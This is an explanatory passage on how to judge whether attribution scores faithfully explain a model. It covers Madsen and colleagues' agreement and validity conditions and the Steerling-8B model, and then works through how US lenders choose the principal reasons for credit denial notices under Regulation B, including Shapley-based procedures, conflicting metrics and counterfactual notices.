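The number of reruns needed depends on the number of features. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether input changes of up to 0.05 can change the output by at least 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula gives five random trials on one feature a 0.92 probability of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. A similar guarantee for ten features changed together takes about 20,000 trials.

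The result also does not apply to every question. For example, the total of any complete method's scores shows exactly how much the model's output changes when the baseline replaces the whole input.

### Two conditions for a faithful score

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the idea of checking scores against interventions into a definition. They work at the company Guide Labs, and they call an attribution faithful, for a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. The first is **agreement**: the scores must predict the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out. In symbols,

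|observed change in the logit − predicted change in the logit| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second is **validity**: the model's training must have covered the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce. Deleting words from the input of an ordinary classifier fails on validity. A probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal state, can fail on agreement, because the model may store information that it never uses.

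They argue that explanations added after training cannot guarantee either condition, so they built a model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy both. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so masked words are familiar inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had done this in fine-tuning, and Steerling-8B extends it to pretraining. Just before the output, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. Each token's logit is then an exact sum of these contributions, so the effect of editing a concept can be calculated by arithmetic. According to Madsen and colleagues, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

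Agreement is harder to achieve for some interventions than for others. Steerling's score for an input token is the change in the logit when a mask replaces that token, so agreement is automatic for single tokens but can fail for pairs. Suppose masking "clever" in a film review lowers the logit by 0.5, masking "superb" lowers it by 1, and masking both lowers it by 3. The scores predict a fall of 1.5, half the actual fall. They are therefore faithful when the interventions mask single tokens, but not when they mask this pair.

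A score can also agree with the effect of an edit when the concept is misnamed. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender. Its score correctly predicts what happens when someone edits the variable, but a reader will attribute the whole effect to sports. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require each label to describe its variable accurately.

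The tolerance applies to a single logit, so it does not correspond to a fixed error in probability. With the other logit held at zero, an error of 0.5 can move the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, or from 0.982 to 0.989. A score can also fail because it misses a shift common to all the logits, even though such a shift changes no probability. Applying the tolerance to a logit difference would avoid this second problem.

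## Credit denial notices: choosing a metric when the law requires accurate reasons

By Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' definition, whether a score is faithful depends on which interventions someone chooses to test. In consumer lending, the law and the purpose of the explanation narrow that choice. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that denies an application to give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell them that they can ask for them. Lenders do this in a letter called an adverse action notice.

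The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, explains the duty in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the rule. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

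According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress required lenders to state their reasons so that they would be less likely to discriminate, and so that applicants could see where they fell short and correct any errors in their records. The duty also applies when lenders use machine-learning models. In 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that made this explicit. It then removed Regulation B's ban on lending practices with unintended discriminatory effects, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Neither step changed the duty to give accurate reasons.

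### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons when a model predicts each applicant's probability of default and the lender denies anyone above a threshold. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe these steps:

1. Group strongly correlated features into factors. Three measures of late payment, for example, become one factor.
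2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Subtract the reference profile's log-odds of default from the applicant's.
4. Divide this difference among the factors with Shapley values, switching factors from the reference profile's values to the applicant's.
5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

In one of their examples, with simulated data, the applicant's predicted probability of default is 0.294, above the threshold of 0.25. The reference profile's probability is 0.016. The age of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59.4% of the difference in log-odds between the two, and recent credit inquiries account for 36.2%, so these are the two reasons for the denial.

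The procedure uses a version of Shapley values from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). Sundararajan and Najmi found that other versions can give credit to features the model does not use, which would be unlawful in a notice. Their version cannot do this, because changing an unused feature never changes the model's output.

### A denial when default is unlikely

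In this example with invented numbers, a lender denies credit when the predicted probability of default is above 0.10. An applicant's probability is 0.15, and the reference profile's is 0.05. The model uses three factors: credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), length of credit history and recent inquiries.

| Factors with the applicant's values | Log-odds of default | Probability of default |
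|---|---|---|
| None (the reference profile) | −2.93 | 0.05 |
| Utilisation | −2.73 | 0.06 |
| History | −2.83 | 0.06 |
| Inquiries | −2.63 | 0.07 |
| Utilisation and history | −2.03 | 0.12 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | −2.43 | 0.08 |
| History and inquiries | −2.53 | 0.07 |
| All three (the applicant) | −1.73 | 0.15 |

The difference to explain is 1.2 in log-odds. High utilisation adds 0.8 if the short history is already included and 0.2 if it is not. History comes first in half of the possible orders, so utilisation gets the average, 0.5. By the same reasoning, history gets 0.4. Inquiries always add 0.3. A notice with two reasons will therefore list utilisation and history.

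Although the lender denies the application, the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to repayment and 0.15 to default. A metric that explains the most probable class would therefore explain why the applicant will probably repay. The next table shows the results of applying comprehensiveness to that class, replacing one factor at a time with its reference value.

| Factor replaced | Share of the log-odds difference | Probability of default afterwards | Comprehensiveness for "will repay" |
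|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| History | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Inquiries | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.03 |

Higher comprehensiveness is better, so the metric ranks inquiries first, although they contributed least to the denial. Explaining only the top output reverses the order of the reasons here, and using logits would not fix that. The same mistake is possible in Nair and colleagues' example, where an applicant with a 0.294 chance of default is also more likely to repay than not. Their procedure avoids it by always explaining the log-odds of default, which rise as the case for denial gets stronger.

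### Three choices behind every metric

Even with the right output, there are several metrics to choose from. Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric for a fixed model as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | How to combine the results |
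|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the output | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Little or no fall | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | The input as features disappear in ranked order | A large fall | Average |
| Infidelity | The input after a chosen set of changes | A change close to the one that the attribution scores predict | Average squared error |

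Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, all present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, depending on the feature. Three explanations score the features differently, and each explanation's rationale is its two highest-scoring features. The values below come from the paper, rescaled so that the output is a probability.

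| Explanation | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Explanation A is best on infidelity because it exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But it is worst on the other two metrics, because the model outputs only 0.05 with just A's two features and still outputs 0.30 with just the other two. Explanation B is best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. All three explain the same output of the same model, so differences in output probability cannot have caused the rankings to change between metrics.

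An explanation that lists two features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between these meanings has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure implies a metric, although it does not include one. An evaluator replaces various groups of factors with their reference values and records how far the log-odds fall each time. A notice's score is the correlation, weighted by group size, between the fall in log-odds and the number of factors in the group that the notice names. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, when notices name the same number of factors, this score ranks them in the same order as the average Shapley share of the named factors.

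With three factors, all six groups have equal weight. In the illustration, the correlation is 0.67 for a notice that names utilisation and history, 0.45 for utilisation and inquiries, and 0.22 for history and inquiries. The average shares are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35.

### Which reference profile?

Shanklin and colleagues then ask which of these choices the legal setting can justify, and find good support for a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender denied an application rather than approving it, so an approved applicant is the natural comparison. One of the CFPB's two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. And an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how they differ from people who only just qualified.

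Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but their example uses a much safer profile, with a default probability of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.25. A notice based on that comparison could name a weakness that many approved applicants share. Such a notice would still be lawful, or at least not obviously unlawful, because the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. The law therefore supports a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one.

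Even a reference near the threshold does not fully determine the reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared one simulated applicant with two groups who had narrowly passed. The applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of their available revolving credit (such as credit cards). One group was a random sample, and the other contained the people the model's decision trees most often grouped with the applicant.

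| Contribution to the difference in log-odds | Random sample | Most similar applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |

People in the random sample also used 53% of their credit on average, so credit use did not set the applicant apart. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment on record, but they used only 27% of their credit, which made credit use the main reason. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. The case still shows that a lender can change the main reason without changing the model or the application.

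### How to divide a joint effect

Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat factors that matter only in combination. In their example, a short history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds together but nothing separately. Late payments and inquiries each have an independent effect.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
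| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries, although improving either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving one alone would not remove the penalty, so both factors would score zero, whereas Shapley values would divide the penalty between them. Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how to rank joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues therefore think that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain why those shares are the right basis for a notice.

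They leave the other two choices, what counts as a favourable response and how to combine the results, to future work. They also adopt log-odds from Nair and colleagues without examining the probability scale, on which Shapley values could rank the factors differently.

### Telling applicants what would have led to approval

A counterfactual notice tells the applicant what change would have led to approval. In the illustration, the log-odds would have to fall by 0.46 to reach the threshold. Replacing the applicant's utilisation or history with the reference value would be enough, but replacing inquiries would not. Suppose the applicant uses 80% of their credit, the reference profile uses 30%, and the log-odds fall evenly as utilisation drops from one to the other. The lender could then tell the applicant that it would have approved the application at 51% utilisation.

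Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the two kinds of notice have different purposes. Principal reasons justify the decision by identifying what counted most against the applicant. Counterfactuals give practical advice but can leave out serious marks against the applicant, as the notice about 51% utilisation leaves out the short credit history.

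European law is more favourable to counterfactuals. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union said it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Regulation B does not even require US lenders to give the direction of the change.

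A counterfactual notice explains the decision, so an unlikely default cannot be mistaken for an approval. But the change needed to reverse the decision still depends on the predicted probability. An applicant with a 0.5 chance of default would need a fall of 2.2 in log-odds to reach the same threshold, almost five times as much. Other things being equal, fewer single changes will be enough to reverse a denial when the model considers the applicant very risky. Confident predictions usually have this disadvantage when a metric counts only changes of class.

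In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often applicants who were denied credit could have gained approval by changing their features. They trained a logistic regression model on home equity loan data. Of the applicants it denied, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had no way to gain approval.

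They then generated notices that named the four features with the highest attribution scores. In 77.3% of the SHAP notices and 92.7% of the LIME notices, none of the four could lead to approval on its own. Many of these failures were unavoidable, because 59.0% of applicants had no such feature. Among the other 41.0%, SHAP named one for just over half and LIME for fewer than one in five.

A notice that names an unchangeable feature can still be accurate, since the model may have denied the application because of it. But applicants may take the notice as advice, and following it can make things worse. For another model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 who would have been approved only by earning at least $581 *less*. A notice that just said "income" would mislead this person. Nair and colleagues recommend preventing such cases by training models so that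 a factor such as late payments can only raise the predicted risk.

Advice can also fail when changing one feature affects another. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who moves to a better-paid job. Their income rises, but their length of employment resets to zero, so the lender may still deny the application.

Cheon and colleagues propose replacing attribution scores with a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor would gain approval with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always leads to approval, and age scores 0 because nobody can change it.

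Under their proposal, only people who could gain approval by changing one feature would receive an explanation. Replacing the current notices with these explanations seems incompatible with Regulation B, which entitles the other applicants to reasons too and does not let lenders omit a principal reason just because the applicant cannot change it. Lenders could avoid the conflict by listing the principal reasons and adding the counterfactual advice separately.
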